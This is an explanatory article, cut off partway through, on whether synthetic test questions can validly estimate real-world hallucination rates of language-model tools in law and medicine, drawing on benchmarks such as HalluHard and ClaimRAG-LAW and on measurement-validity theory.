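# Can synthetic question sets validly estimate real-world hallucination rates in law and medicine?

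## What is a real-world hallucination rate, and what is a synthetic question set?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text and writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, as do research tools for lawyers and assistants for clinicians. A hallucination is output from such a system that is false or that wrongly presents a source as supporting it. Familiar examples are an invented court case and a wrong drug dose. Either can do serious harm, so law firms, hospitals and regulators want to know how often hallucinations occur in ordinary use.

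Most published rates come from tests instead. Researchers assemble a few hundred or a few thousand questions, run a system on them, mark its answers and report the share that were wrong. Most of these tests use synthetic questions, which a person, a template or a model composed for a test. An authentic question is one that somebody asked because they wanted to know the answer. The two kinds of question can produce very different error rates. Part of the difference arises because evaluators disagree about what to count, whichever questions they use.

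### What evaluators count as a hallucination

In an invented example, a clinical software assistant finds a guideline that recommends 5 mg of a drug for adults, and writes an answer from it. If the answer gives the adult dose as 50 mg, it contains a false statement. If it gives 2 mg as the dose for children and cites the guideline, which covers only adults, the answer is misgrounded, meaning that it cites a source that does not support it or does not apply. It is misgrounded even if 2 mg is the right dose for a child. The answer might also say, correctly and without a citation, that the drug comes as a tablet, which the guideline does not mention. This statement is merely unsupported by the text that the software found. Some hallucination scores include such statements, although few doctors would complain about them.

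Such scores developed around retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system first fetches documents and then writes an answer from them. This is meant to tie the answer to text that a reader can check. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Tamber, Bao and colleagues, reports that models still often add unsupported information or contradict the documents. The paper describes a ranking that the company Vectara has kept since 2023 using an automatic detector. Measures of this sort assess fidelity to the supplied text, so a summary that repeats a mistake in its source passes, while one that adds a true fact missing from the source fails.

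Academic surveys usually divide hallucinations into factuality hallucinations, which conflict with the world, and faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the prompt or the supplied text. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) both use this split. The latter gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying that the regulator rejected the vaccine is unfaithful to the article. The taxonomy also notes that the field uses several overlapping schemes and has not settled on one. Misgrounded citations fit the two categories badly because the claim itself may be true, and the error is in what the answer says about its source.

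Definitions of hallucination differ on borderline cases. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements", which excludes anything true. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) includes a correct statement if nothing in the model's training data supports it. In *HalluScore* (2026), a benchmark (a fixed test for comparing models), annotators separate hallucinations from other errors. They count a misreading of the question as a hallucination, but not a cautious answer. When the main answer is right but includes a wrong detail, they mark it as free of hallucination and record the faulty passage separately. Such an answer does contain a hallucination under the definition at the start of this section, so the same outputs could yield a different rate. Researchers who test legal tools often judge correctness and groundedness (whether the cited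 source supports the claim) separately.

### The quantity to estimate

A real-world hallucination rate belongs to a given system, in the hands of given users, over a given period. All the questions those users put to the system in that time make up the target population. Suppose an evaluator sorts the questions into types, such as looking up a deadline or comparing two lines of cases. The rate is then

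R = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₖeₖ

where each w is the share of real use that falls to one type, each e is the system's error rate on that type, and the shares add up to 1.

At a hypothetical law firm, lawyers use a research assistant for simple look-ups 70% of the time, for comparisons of cases 25% of the time and for obscure points 5% of the time. The assistant errs on 1% of the look-ups, 8% of the comparisons and 40% of the obscure points, so the firm's overall error rate is 0.7 + 2.0 + 2.0, or 4.7%. A test with equal numbers of each type would give 16.3% for the same assistant. At a second firm, where the shares are 40%, 40% and 20%, the same assistant would have an error rate of 11.6% because the lawyers there ask harder questions.

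The system must be described as exactly as the users. A model's answers depend on its version, the operator's standing instructions, whether it can search the web and how much computation it spends before replying. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, notes that the company ran its tests in a research environment or through its programming interface, and that ChatGPT may produce slightly different output. The reported scores are also the highest achieved at any effort setting, and customers may use a different one.

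The announcement gives GPT-6 Astra a rate of 4.2% on an internal hallucination benchmark, against 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page and found that on launch day the rates changed to 2% and 9.4% for a time, then returned to the original figures. A company spokesperson said that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version, the software around it and the run. Noise of that size is about as large as the 4.2% itself. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the accompanying technical document does not give the number of test items. The figures may show that Astra errs about a third as often as Sol on the same questions, but readers cannot use either figure as R, because the questions are undisclosed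 and readers cannot match them to a population of users.

### Claims, answers and refusals

Evaluators also choose whether to count claims or answers. The claim-level rate is the share of individual factual statements that are hallucinations, and the answer-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one hallucination. The two rates differ more when answers are long.

Suppose 2% of a system's claims are false, and each claim is right or wrong independently of the rest. An answer with n claims then has a probability of 0.98ⁿ of containing no false claims, and of 1 − 0.98ⁿ of containing at least one. The probability of at least one false claim is 9.6% for an answer with 5 claims and 33.2% for an answer with 20.

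Assuming independence is a simplification, because a model that has confused one case with another will probably get the court, the date and the holding wrong together. If false claims appeared only in answers where every claim was false, 2% of the 20-claim answers would contain any. If no answer contained more than one false claim, 40% would. A claim-level rate of 2% is therefore compatible with any answer-level rate between 2% and 40% at that length, and converting one into the other requires knowing how the errors cluster.

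OpenAI has measured error rates per claim and per response for the same models. Aigazine, a news site, reported from OpenAI's technical document on GPT-5.2 that 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect, while 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. For the older GPT-5 Thinking, the rates were 1.1% and 7.3%. An advertisement could truthfully quote either rate, although the response rate is roughly seven times the claim rate for both models. The two rates may not use the same threshold for an error, since only the response rate is described as counting "major" errors.

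Refusals cause a similar problem. A model that replies "I don't know" has not hallucinated, but the evaluator must decide whether to keep the question in the denominator. OpenAI reports results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that each have one right answer. Dividing those results gives the last two rows below.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No answer given | 52% | 1% |
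| Right answer | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong answer | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions attempted | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

gpt-5-thinking-mini hallucinates about a third as often as o4-mini over all questions, but the gap is much narrower over the questions each model attempted. The two models have nearly the same accuracy, and OpenAI argues from this that ranking models by accuracy alone rewards guessing. The real-world hallucination rate covers every question users ask, so its denominator should include refusals. A report of this rate also has to give the refusal rate, because a system that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of zero.

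### Kinds of question set

The cheapest way to obtain questions is to have a model write them. A developer gives the model a document, such as a judgment or a treatment guideline, and the model writes a question that the document answers, together with the answer. That answer serves as the ground truth, which is what evaluators treat as correct when marking. The developer can produce a new set whenever the old one has leaked into the training data of newer models. But every question made this way has an answer in a known document, while a real legal or medical question may not.

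Templates allow tighter control. An evaluator writes a sentence with a gap and fills it from a list, so that only one thing varies. HalluHard, a hallucination benchmark from February 2026, did this in a side experiment with 350 short questions. Some concerned real but obscure items, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations. Others used the same wording for papers and artworks that do not exist, making them false-premise questions, which assume something untrue. The models declined to answer more often about the invented items and had more trouble with the obscure real ones. HalluHard suggests that real items leave just enough trace in the training data to prompt a guess. A template set can isolate an effect like this, but the evaluator chooses how many questions go in each category, and that number has no connection with how often people ask such questions.

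Professional exams come with official answers and, often, human scores for comparison. However, an exam question normally contains the facts a candidate needs and few irrelevant ones, whereas clients and patients leave out relevant facts and include irrelevant ones. Practising lawyers and clinicians can write questions closer to their daily work, but this is expensive, so the sets are small. These experts also phrase questions with the knowledge of what matters in the answer, so their questions may suit testing a tool for specialists better than one for the public.

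An evaluator may keep only the questions that models get wrong, no matter who wrote them. Hard questions can distinguish between strong systems when easy ones no longer do, but selecting them raises the error rate by design. OpenAI built several of the safety tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) around cases its existing models handled poorly. The card warns that the error rates on these tests "are not representative of average production traffic".

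Another method turns a question into a conversation by having a second model play the user. OpenAI does this in the same document for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The simulated users respond to what the model writes and are deliberately adversarial. These tests measure the share of the model's messages that comply with safety policy rather than a hallucination rate, but hallucination tests also use simulated users.

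Recorded questions come from logs of actual use. They preserve spelling mistakes, missing facts and wrong assumptions, but only a random sample also preserves the proportions in which people ask about different things. For its hallucination test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. These questions were therefore selected because a model had apparently failed on them, and OpenAI says it expects the resulting rates to be much higher than those in production. Such a set can inform some of the error rates e in the formula but provides little information about the shares w.

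### HalluHard, step by step

HalluHard combines several of these methods, and its designers built it to be hard. The procedure for law and medicine runs as follows.

1. The researchers compiled 950 seed questions, each of which opens a conversation. The seeds cover legal cases, medical guidelines, academic research and coding, and experts reviewed them.
2. The system under test answers a seed question. It has to give a citation in the text for its factual assertions.
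3. A language model writes a follow-up question, and later a second one, so that each conversation has three answers. The system sees the whole conversation each time.
4. For the published comparison the researchers used 100 seeds in each of these fields and drew five claims from every answer. That makes at most 100 × 3 × 5 = 1,500 claims per field for each system.
5. A model judge, meaning a language model that marks the answers of another, searches the web, opens the full text of the cited source where it can, and checks whether the source supports the claim. Model judges make mistakes of their own.

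The hallucination rate is the share of claims that fail, averaged over the three turns. Drawing a fixed number of claims per answer stops a model from improving its score by writing very little. The published results include these:

| System | Legal cases | Medical guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 35.6% | 48.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 85.6% |
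| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0% | 29.2% |

These models predate GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so the rates should not be applied to current systems. In every field, the judge found far more claims that the cited source failed to support than references that failed outright. Some of those unsupported claims may well be true, so 29.2% is not the share of medical statements that were false. On the research questions, web search cut reference failures for Claude Opus 4.5 from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of claims still lacked support in the cited source.

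The benchmark's overall figure for Claude Opus 4.5 with search, 30.2%, also needs care because it averages claim-level rates from three fields with an answer-level rate from coding. For coding, the researchers counted whole responses with at least one hallucination.

Hallucination rates also depend on reasoning effort and conversation length. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning before the answer, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. In the fields that require citations, rates rose in later turns, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from a first answer reappeared later. Errors in one conversation are therefore not independent. If most of a tool's users ask only one question, an average over three turns gives too much weight to the later, worse answers.

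Aigazine reports that OpenAI measured a false-claim rate of 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, using prompts it had designed to resemble ChatGPT conversations. On HalluHard's legal and medical questions, the same model with web search has claim-level hallucination rates of 35.6% and 48.8%, about 45 and 60 times as high. The tests cover different subjects at different levels of difficulty, and their definitions differ because HalluHard penalises a true claim with a bad citation. A hospital could not predict the rate on its wards from either figure unless it also knew what its doctors ask and how the system performs on those questions.

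## What has to be true for a synthetic estimate to be valid?

Psychologists faced the hospital's problem long before language models existed. They tested people in a quiet room and wanted to draw conclusions about work, school or illness. Measurement theory grew out of this effort. Its central concept is validity, the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion someone draws from a score. Validity has several kinds, and a synthetic test of a legal or medical system can have one kind and lack another.

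### Kinds of validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, describe four types of validation, two of which compare test scores with an outside measure, called the criterion. These establish predictive validity if the criterion is measured later, and concurrent validity if it is measured at about the same time. For example, a hospital could score several clinical assistants on a synthetic test and then audit their answers on the wards for three months. If the assistants with the highest hallucination rates on the test also err most on the wards, the test has predictive validity. The test questions need not resemble ward questions. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but a block test may predict something he does care about.

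A correlation between test and real-world hallucination rates can show predictive validity, but it doesn't show whether the rates match. Three assistants might hallucinate in 10%, 20% and 30% of test answers and in 1%, 2% and 3% of answers on a hospital ward. The correlation would be perfect, even though every test rate is ten times too high. The hospital could safely use such a test to choose an assistant, but it would need to audit ward answers to discover the tenfold error.

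Content validity concerns coverage. The investigator defines a universe of items and samples systematically from it. For an employment law tool, the universe might be every question employment lawyers ask it. A question set written entirely from Supreme Court judgments would miss their questions about filing deadlines and settlement clauses.

Construct validity matters when no criterion or set of test items fully defines what is being measured, as with anxiety or legal reasoning. A test that counts every badly formatted citation as an invented case partly measures formatting. A hallucination rate seems easier to measure than anxiety, since an auditor could in principle mark every answer, but Cronbach and Meehl warn that a criterion may be no better than the test it is used to check. They imagine a psychiatrist who rates a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter.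 Hurried doctors auditing a model's answers on a ward could be just as fallible.

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Samuel Messick brought these types together under construct validity and argued that validity is a property of what a score means, not of the test itself. He names two main threats to validity: a test may leave out part of the construct, or its scores may reflect something irrelevant, which can make the test too hard or too easy. What counts as irrelevant depends on the conclusion drawn from the scores. For example, spelling mistakes in patients' questions are an irrelevant difficulty when measuring a model's medical knowledge, but they belong in a test that estimates its error rate with patients, because patients make them.

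Messick also cautions that realistic simulations can contain clues that make a task easier. A doctor who writes a lifelike case about malaria will probably include the patient's recent trip, while a real patient may not think to mention it.

The measurement theorist Michael Kane treats validation as an argument that runs from a performance to a decision. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to his framework, lists four inferences in that argument: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implications. In a hypothetical case, a vendor tests a clinical assistant on 300 synthetic questions and a doctor finds hallucinations in 15 answers.

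- Scoring leads from the text of each answer to the doctor's verdict.
- Generalisation leads from 15 in 300 to the rate on all the questions that the vendor might have written in the same way. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 8%.
- Extrapolation leads from that rate to the rate on the wards.
- Implications are the decisions that follow, such as letting junior doctors use the assistant unsupervised.

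By writing 30,000 questions the vendor could make the interval very narrow, and would still know no more about the wards.

### Representative questions and "ecological validity"

The psychologist Egon Brunswik devoted much of his work to the extrapolation step. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) describes his complaint that psychologists sampled people carefully but generalised freely from whatever situations they had put those people in. His remedy, representative design, was to sample situations at random from the environment of interest, or to construct situations that preserve its properties. In a 1944 study, an experimenter followed a student through her daily routine over four weeks, stopping her 180 times at random intervals to ask her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. The equivalent at a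 law firm would be to interrupt lawyers at random moments and record what they were about to ask.

The choice of questions can greatly change a result. Dhami and colleagues describe a 1991 experiment in which Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting tested whether people are overconfident about their general knowledge. On randomly sampled questions about German cities, participants answered 71.7% correctly with average confidence of 70.8%. On questions the experimenters had selected, they answered 52.9% correctly with average confidence of 66.7%. Participants looked overconfident only on the selected questions. A later review of 130 data sets found the same pattern, even after controlling for question difficulty.

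Dhami and colleagues also found nine studies that compared how people weigh evidence in representative and unrepresentative cases. Six reported differences, but three did not. Brunswik conceded that it is hard to define the population to sample from. The same problem arises for a chatbot whose users may ask about anything.

The term "ecological validity" also comes from Brunswik, but he used it more narrowly, to mean the correlation between a cue and what it indicates. In a passage quoted by the Brunswik Society (2022), he calls it "a statistical concept based on the principles of contingency or correlation". In a bail hearing, for example, the ecological validity of a defendant's community ties is how well they predict whether the defendant will abscond.

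According to *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, Martin Orne later adapted the term to mean that findings carry over from the laboratory to the outside world. The article defends both uses. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) argue in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems* that researchers seldom define the term and often use it to dismiss experiments. They advise naming the specific context of interest instead. An evaluator can check a description such as "questions that night-shift nurses type into this hospital's assistant", but not one as vague as "realistic medical questions". Evaluators of language models have mostly adopted Orne's sense. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language model evaluation, treats ecological and predictive validity together, as the question of whether scores support claims about future behaviour or behaviour in deployment.

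Realism, accurate marking and the ability to predict errors in practice are separate properties of a test. A real patient's question about stopping a blood thinner before dental work is realistic, but if the marker relies on a superseded guideline, a correct answer will count as a hallucination. No lawyer asks about statutes that do not exist, but a test built on such questions could still predict errors in practice if the tools that most readily describe invented statutes are also the ones that most often misstate real ones.

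Whether a synthetic estimate is valid has to be tested empirically, and the HalluHard side experiment gives some reason for doubt, since models had more trouble with obscure real items than with invented ones. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), which concerns AI agents, argues that success on benchmarks in general remains disconnected from value in deployment.

### Five premises

To get from a synthetic score to the hallucination rate among all the questions that users ask, an evaluator needs five premises.

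1. The definition of a hallucination captures the errors that matter.
2. The marking is correct.
3. The questions represent the target population.
4. The system tested is the system that people use.
5. People use it in the way that the test assumes.

The definition of hallucination fails if it is too narrow or too broad for the decision the estimate will inform. A vendor that counts only invented cases could report a rate of 1% for a tool that, in another 12% of its answers, cites real cases for things they do not hold. The 1% is accurate, but a lawyer responsible for a brief also needs to know about the 12%. A definition that counts every statement missing from the retrieved documents is too broad.

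A judge can miss hallucinations or wrongly flag sound answers, and wrong flags matter most when real hallucinations are rare. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of sound answers, a system that never hallucinates would have a measured hallucination rate of 5%.

The premise about questions is the hardest for synthetic sets to meet. If the mix of question types is wrong, an evaluator who knows the real shares can correct it by reweighting. Reweighting does not help when the test questions within a type differ from the real ones. The law firm's overall rate of 4.7% in the earlier example assumes that its assistant errs on 1% of look-ups. But the evaluator may have measured that 1% only on questions that named the jurisdiction. If the lawyers leave it out 40% of the time, and the assistant errs on 6% of those questions, the true rate on look-ups is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 6%, or 3%. The firm's overall rate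 is then 6.1%, even though the shares of each question type were correct.

This premise also fails when test questions leak into training data, because a model does better on questions it was trained on than on new questions of the same kind. Several research groups have directly compared composed questions with authentic ones. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that evaluators report which users and settings their items leave out and how far this limits generalisation.

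The tested system may differ from the one in use even when both have the same name. A hospital may connect a model to its own guidelines, some of them out of date, while the vendor tested the model with a clean set of documents. Vendors also replace models without changing the product's name, so a rate measured in March may not apply to the system in use in June.

The last premise is that the test reflects how people use the system. Many tests pose one complete question and mark one answer, but real users may attach a long file, ask again until they like the reply, or challenge a correct answer. These habits can change the error rate. For example, a system might err in 12% of answers that follow a user's objection and 4% of the rest. If a quarter of all answers follow an objection, its overall error rate is 6%. Users' behaviour also affects how much harm errors do. If a lawyer opens every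 cited case, most of the errors will stay out of court, even though the hallucination rate is unchanged.

False assumptions can also cancel out. If the test questions are hard enough to double the error rate and the marker misses half of the hallucinations, the reported rate will be correct by accident. If the evaluator later uses a marker that catches every hallucination, the reported rate will double although the system is no worse. A single agreement between a test and an audit is therefore fairly weak evidence that the test is sound. Agreement across several systems and groups of users is much better evidence, because the same two mistakes would have to cancel every time.

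### Four uses of a score

Few users of a test need all five premises. A regulator deciding whether a product needs a warning label may only need to know that errors occur, and a hospital choosing between two products needs only to know how they rank. The table shows what each kind of claim requires.

| Claim | Definition and marking | Questions | System and manner of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system makes errors | Sound for one answer | Any question will do | Must match real use only if the claim is about real use |
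| System A errs less than system B | Must not favour A or B | Must rank A and B as real questions would | Must not reverse the ranking |
| The system has improved | The same before and after | Not leaked, and not chosen for the old version's failures | Must not reverse the direction of change |
| The error rate in use is x% | Sound throughout | Must represent the target population | Must match real use |

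If a legal research tool cites a judgment and a check of court records shows it was invented, that proves the tool can invent judgments, even if a researcher wrote the question to provoke the error. Showing that a tool doesn't invent judgments is far harder. If it makes no errors on 300 questions, its true error rate on questions of that kind could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence, and the rate on other kinds of questions could be higher.

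A synthetic test can rank two systems correctly even if it misestimates their hallucination rates. A judge that is equally harsh on both systems distorts their rates but not their order, provided that it flags hallucinated answers more often than sound ones. However, the ranking can be wrong if the test's mix of questions differs from the mix in practice. For example, system A might err on 1% of look-ups and 20% of case comparisons, and system B on 3% and 10%. On a test with equal numbers of each, A's rate is 10.5% and B's is 6.5%. At a firm where look-ups make up 90% of the questions, A's rate is 2.9% and B's is 3.7%, so a firm that relied on the test would buy the worse tool. If A did better on both types, it would rank first with any mix. Evaluators can guard against this by publishing results for each type of question.

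Developers often build a test from questions that an existing model got wrong, as OpenAI did for several of its GPT-6 Astra safety tests. Such a test can make a newer model look better when it isn't. If two models each err on 5% of all questions and their errors are unrelated, then on a set of the older model's failures, the older model's recorded error rate is 100% and the newer model's is about 5%. Successive models usually also differ in real ways, and a fresh set of questions is needed to separate those differences from this effect.

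A synthetic test can still track progress even if it measures the real-world rate poorly. *EvalSafetyGap* notes that a benchmark that responds to a meaningful change in a system can be useful even when it represents a broad capability poorly. For example, a developer who fixes how a tool retrieves case law can use 200 synthetic questions to check whether the fix worked.

Only a statement such as "this assistant hallucinates in 3% of its answers on our wards" requires every premise to hold in full. It is also the kind of statement buyers and insurers most want. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that evaluators state the intended interpretation, the population, the test procedure and the decision at stake before interpreting a difference between scores. Published hallucination rates would be easier to use if they included these four details.

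### What benchmark designers do

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, November 2025) reviews how well the designers of language model benchmarks justify their claims. The team started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both a benchmark and language models. GPT-4o mini screened out unsuitable papers, leaving 522. The team's 29 expert reviewers then narrowed these to 445 and answered 21 questions about each one, covering what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its designers' claims.

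| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Used at least some items written by a language model | 31.2% |
| Used random sampling for at least some items | 17.1% |
| Chose items only because they were readily available | 12.3% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
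| Offered evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Among the benchmarks that gave a definition, 47.8% defined a concept whose meaning is contested, a group that would include hallucination. The low figure for random sampling matters most for real-world rates, because without some form of probability sampling there is no statistical basis for extending a score to questions outside the set. Bean and colleagues give the example of an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score would not predict how it handles larger ones. Bar exam questions could mislead in the same way because their facts are tidy.

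These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers benchmarks of all kinds from academic conferences, so it leaves out many company tests and many legal and medical benchmarks published in specialist journals. It also focuses more on how benchmarks are designed than on how they relate to a particular product, so a hospital can learn little from it about whether the tested system matches its own.

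Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, each with a checklist. Designers should define the phenomenon they want to measure, measure only that, and build a representative set of items. They should acknowledge the limits of any data they reuse, prepare for leaks into training data, and compare models with proper statistics. They should also analyse the models' errors and justify the benchmark's construct validity. A hallucination test could satisfy nearly all of these recommendations and still give the wrong rate for a given hospital, because a set that represents "medical questions" may not represent what that hospital's staff ask.

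*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis by one of the review's co-authors that appeared online in February 2026, tries to measure construct validity from the scores of many models on many benchmarks. Psychologists analyse human test scores with latent factor models, which explain results on many tests by a few unobserved abilities. When researchers apply these to language models, the main "ability" they find largely reflects the model's size, because larger models do better at almost everything. Observational scaling laws, a rival method from computer science, do not account for measurement error and fit the particular benchmarks too closely.

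Kearns combines the latent factor model with scaling laws. In his structured capabilities model, a language model's size affects its capabilities, and its scores depend on those capabilities and measurement error. He fitted all three approaches to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. His model fitted the data better than the latent factor model on measures that penalise complexity, and it predicted scores on unseen benchmarks more accurately than the scaling laws did.

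Given the finding about size, scores on a synthetic hallucination test will probably correlate with error rates in use across a range of small and large models, simply because larger models do better on both. That correlation would be little help to a law firm choosing between two large models of similar size. Kearns's method predicts benchmark scores from other benchmark scores, so to estimate a hallucination rate in practice it would need at least some rates measured in practice, and these are scarce.

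## Do synthetic questions give the same results as questions written or asked by people?

Even without error rates from practice, researchers can test the same systems on generated questions and on questions from people, then compare the results. Several groups have done this since 2024, but their human questions came from very different sources. Paid crowdworkers wrote some, and a lawyer wrote others to test software. The rest are the only authentic ones, because they came from students and company chatbot users who needed the answers.

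### What generation from a document builds in

The legal benchmark ClaimRAG-LAW illustrates how a model turns a document into a test. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli built it from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in English, and Luxembourg's civil code, in French (*Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*, 2026).

1. A program split each law into passages of about 1,300 tokens (words or parts of words).
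2. GPT-4 judged whether a passage held enough explicit and unambiguous information for a question of a given type. If it did not, GPT-4 skipped that type.
3. Otherwise GPT-4 wrote a question, an answer "fully and explicitly supported by the text", and the reasoning behind the answer.
4. For harder questions, GPT-4 received 70 to 75 neighbouring passages at once, with instructions to write a question that no single passage could answer.
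5. A lawyer with a doctorate checked the questions and answers. The lawyer also recorded whether a citizen, a civil officer or a legal expert would be likely to ask each question.

GPT-4 produced 369 question-answer pairs, of which 317 remain in the benchmark, 149 on the GDPR and 168 on the civil code. The lawyer spent 55 hours on these and on a related set of claims.

ClaimRAG-LAW contains almost no questions that the two laws don't answer, because GPT-4 skipped unsuitable passages. A tenant might ask a civil code assistant how long the city housing office takes to reply to complaints. The code doesn't cover this, so the assistant should say it doesn't know, but it might invent a number instead. A test made only of answerable questions would miss this kind of error. The main exceptions in ClaimRAG-LAW are 13 false-premise questions, 4% of the set, which GPT-4 wrote on purpose.

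GPT-4 also had the text of the law when it wrote the questions, so they can use the law's terms. One question is when personal data may go to a third country "without an adequacy decision or appropriate safeguards". An office manager with the same problem might ask whether she can use an American payroll company. Her question contains none of the regulation's terms, and she may not realise that a payroll involves personal data.

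A model that writes questions passage by passage also spreads them evenly across the document. A rule on boundary hedges can get as many questions as a rule on unpaid rent, although tenants and landlords probably ask about rent far more often.

These properties can affect the error rate in opposite directions. Clear wording and guaranteed answers should lower it, while uniform coverage may raise it by including obscure provisions that were rare in the model's training data. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people who represent themselves in court may get more hallucinations than lawyers, because they use everyday words for legal concepts and start from popular misconceptions. That is plausible, but the paper does not measure it.

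Medical researchers generate questions in similar ways. For *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a model proposed "surrogate user questions" about childhood infections and cystic fibrosis, and a researcher kept those that seemed interpretable and realistic. One was how to treat a four-year-old's cough. A parent could easily ask that, but the researcher's judgment that it is realistic doesn't show how often parents do, or what else they would put in the message. The dataset supports research on detecting hallucinations, which doesn't require those frequencies, but they would be needed to estimate the error rate on parents' questions.

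### Finding the right document

In a RAG system, the wording of a question affects which documents the system retrieves before the model answers. Kucia and Gawlik (2026) studied this in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, using a chatbot for students at Warsaw University of Technology. They generated 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and PDFs with the default settings of Google's Gemini Notebook. They also surveyed students for questions about their studies that they had recently needed answered. After removing duplicates, they had 322 questions from 89 students.

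The generated questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' questions 6.8. One generated question was about which administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester, whereas students wrote things like "Timetable?" and "Session end date?". *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) also found that real search queries are shorter than generated ones.

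The topics differed too. Class schedules made up 27.0% of the students' questions and 8.3% of the generated ones. The academic calendar made up 7.5% of the students' questions and none of the generated ones. Internships came up over four times as often in the generated questions as in the students' questions.

Two people who knew the faculty's documents tried to match each student question to a page that answered it. They found none for 157 of the 322 questions (49%), because these needed live data or personal details, or were too vague. Kucia and Gawlik ran their search test on the other 165, so even the student half of the comparison leaves out the questions that the chatbot had no page to answer from.

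They measured Hit@5, the share of questions for which the right source appears among the top five search results. They tried two kinds of search on two databases, ChromaDB and Qdrant. Dense search turns texts into lists of numbers and looks for passages close in meaning to the question. Hybrid search adds BM25, an older method that looks for shared keywords.

| Search method | Hit@5, generated questions | Hit@5, student questions | Seconds per question |
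|---|---|---|---|
| Dense (ChromaDB) | 0.820 | 0.527 | 0.33 |
| Dense (Qdrant) | 0.849 | 0.545 | 1.57 |
| Hybrid (Qdrant) | 0.896 | 0.527 | 2.70 |

Every method did far worse on the students' questions. Hybrid search ranked first on the generated questions but not on the students', which Kucia and Gawlik describe as an inverted ranking. The inversion is slight, since scores of 0.545 and 0.527 amount to 90 and 87 hits out of 165. The evidence that hybrid search lost its advantage is stronger, and the loss is easy to explain because BM25 has very few keywords to match in a one-word question. A developer who relied on the generated questions would have chosen hybrid search, the slowest method, without improving results for these students.

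None of the methods beat a fixed list of pages, either. The students' questions concentrated on so few pages that returning the five most requested pages for every question would also have scored 0.545. The same approach would have scored only 0.233 on the generated questions.

The larger size of the generated set does not explain the gap. Kucia and Gawlik drew 1,000 random samples of 165 generated questions, and hybrid search never scored below 0.824. The choice of topics does not explain it either, because scores were lower on students' questions in six of the seven largest categories that the two sets share. The exception was class schedules, where a student's single keyword led straight to the main schedule page and the generated questions were needlessly elaborate. Reweighting the generated questions to match the topics students ask about would therefore probably leave much of the gap.

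The students' questions are imperfect evidence of real use. People may write less in a survey than they would to a chatbot, so real questions may be longer than those in the sample. Many students also contributed several questions, so the sample is less informative than 322 independent questions would be.

Hit@5 is also not a hallucination rate. To get from one to the other, an evaluator needs to know what the system does when the search fails. Let h be the share of questions for which the search succeeds, a the hallucination rate on those questions and b the rate on the others. The overall rate is

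e = ha + (1 − h)b

Suppose a system hallucinates on 3% of questions when its search succeeds and 20% when the search fails. The search succeeds on 85% of the generated questions but only 54% of the students' questions, so the overall hallucination rate is about 5.6% on the generated questions and 10.8% on the students'. If the system refuses to answer whenever the search fails, those rates fall to 2.6% and 1.6%. The students would then see fewer hallucinations than the generated test predicts, and many more refusals.

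### When generated questions work well

Researchers who evaluate search engines have had more success with generated queries. They often compare rankings with Kendall's tau, which looks at every possible pair of systems:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

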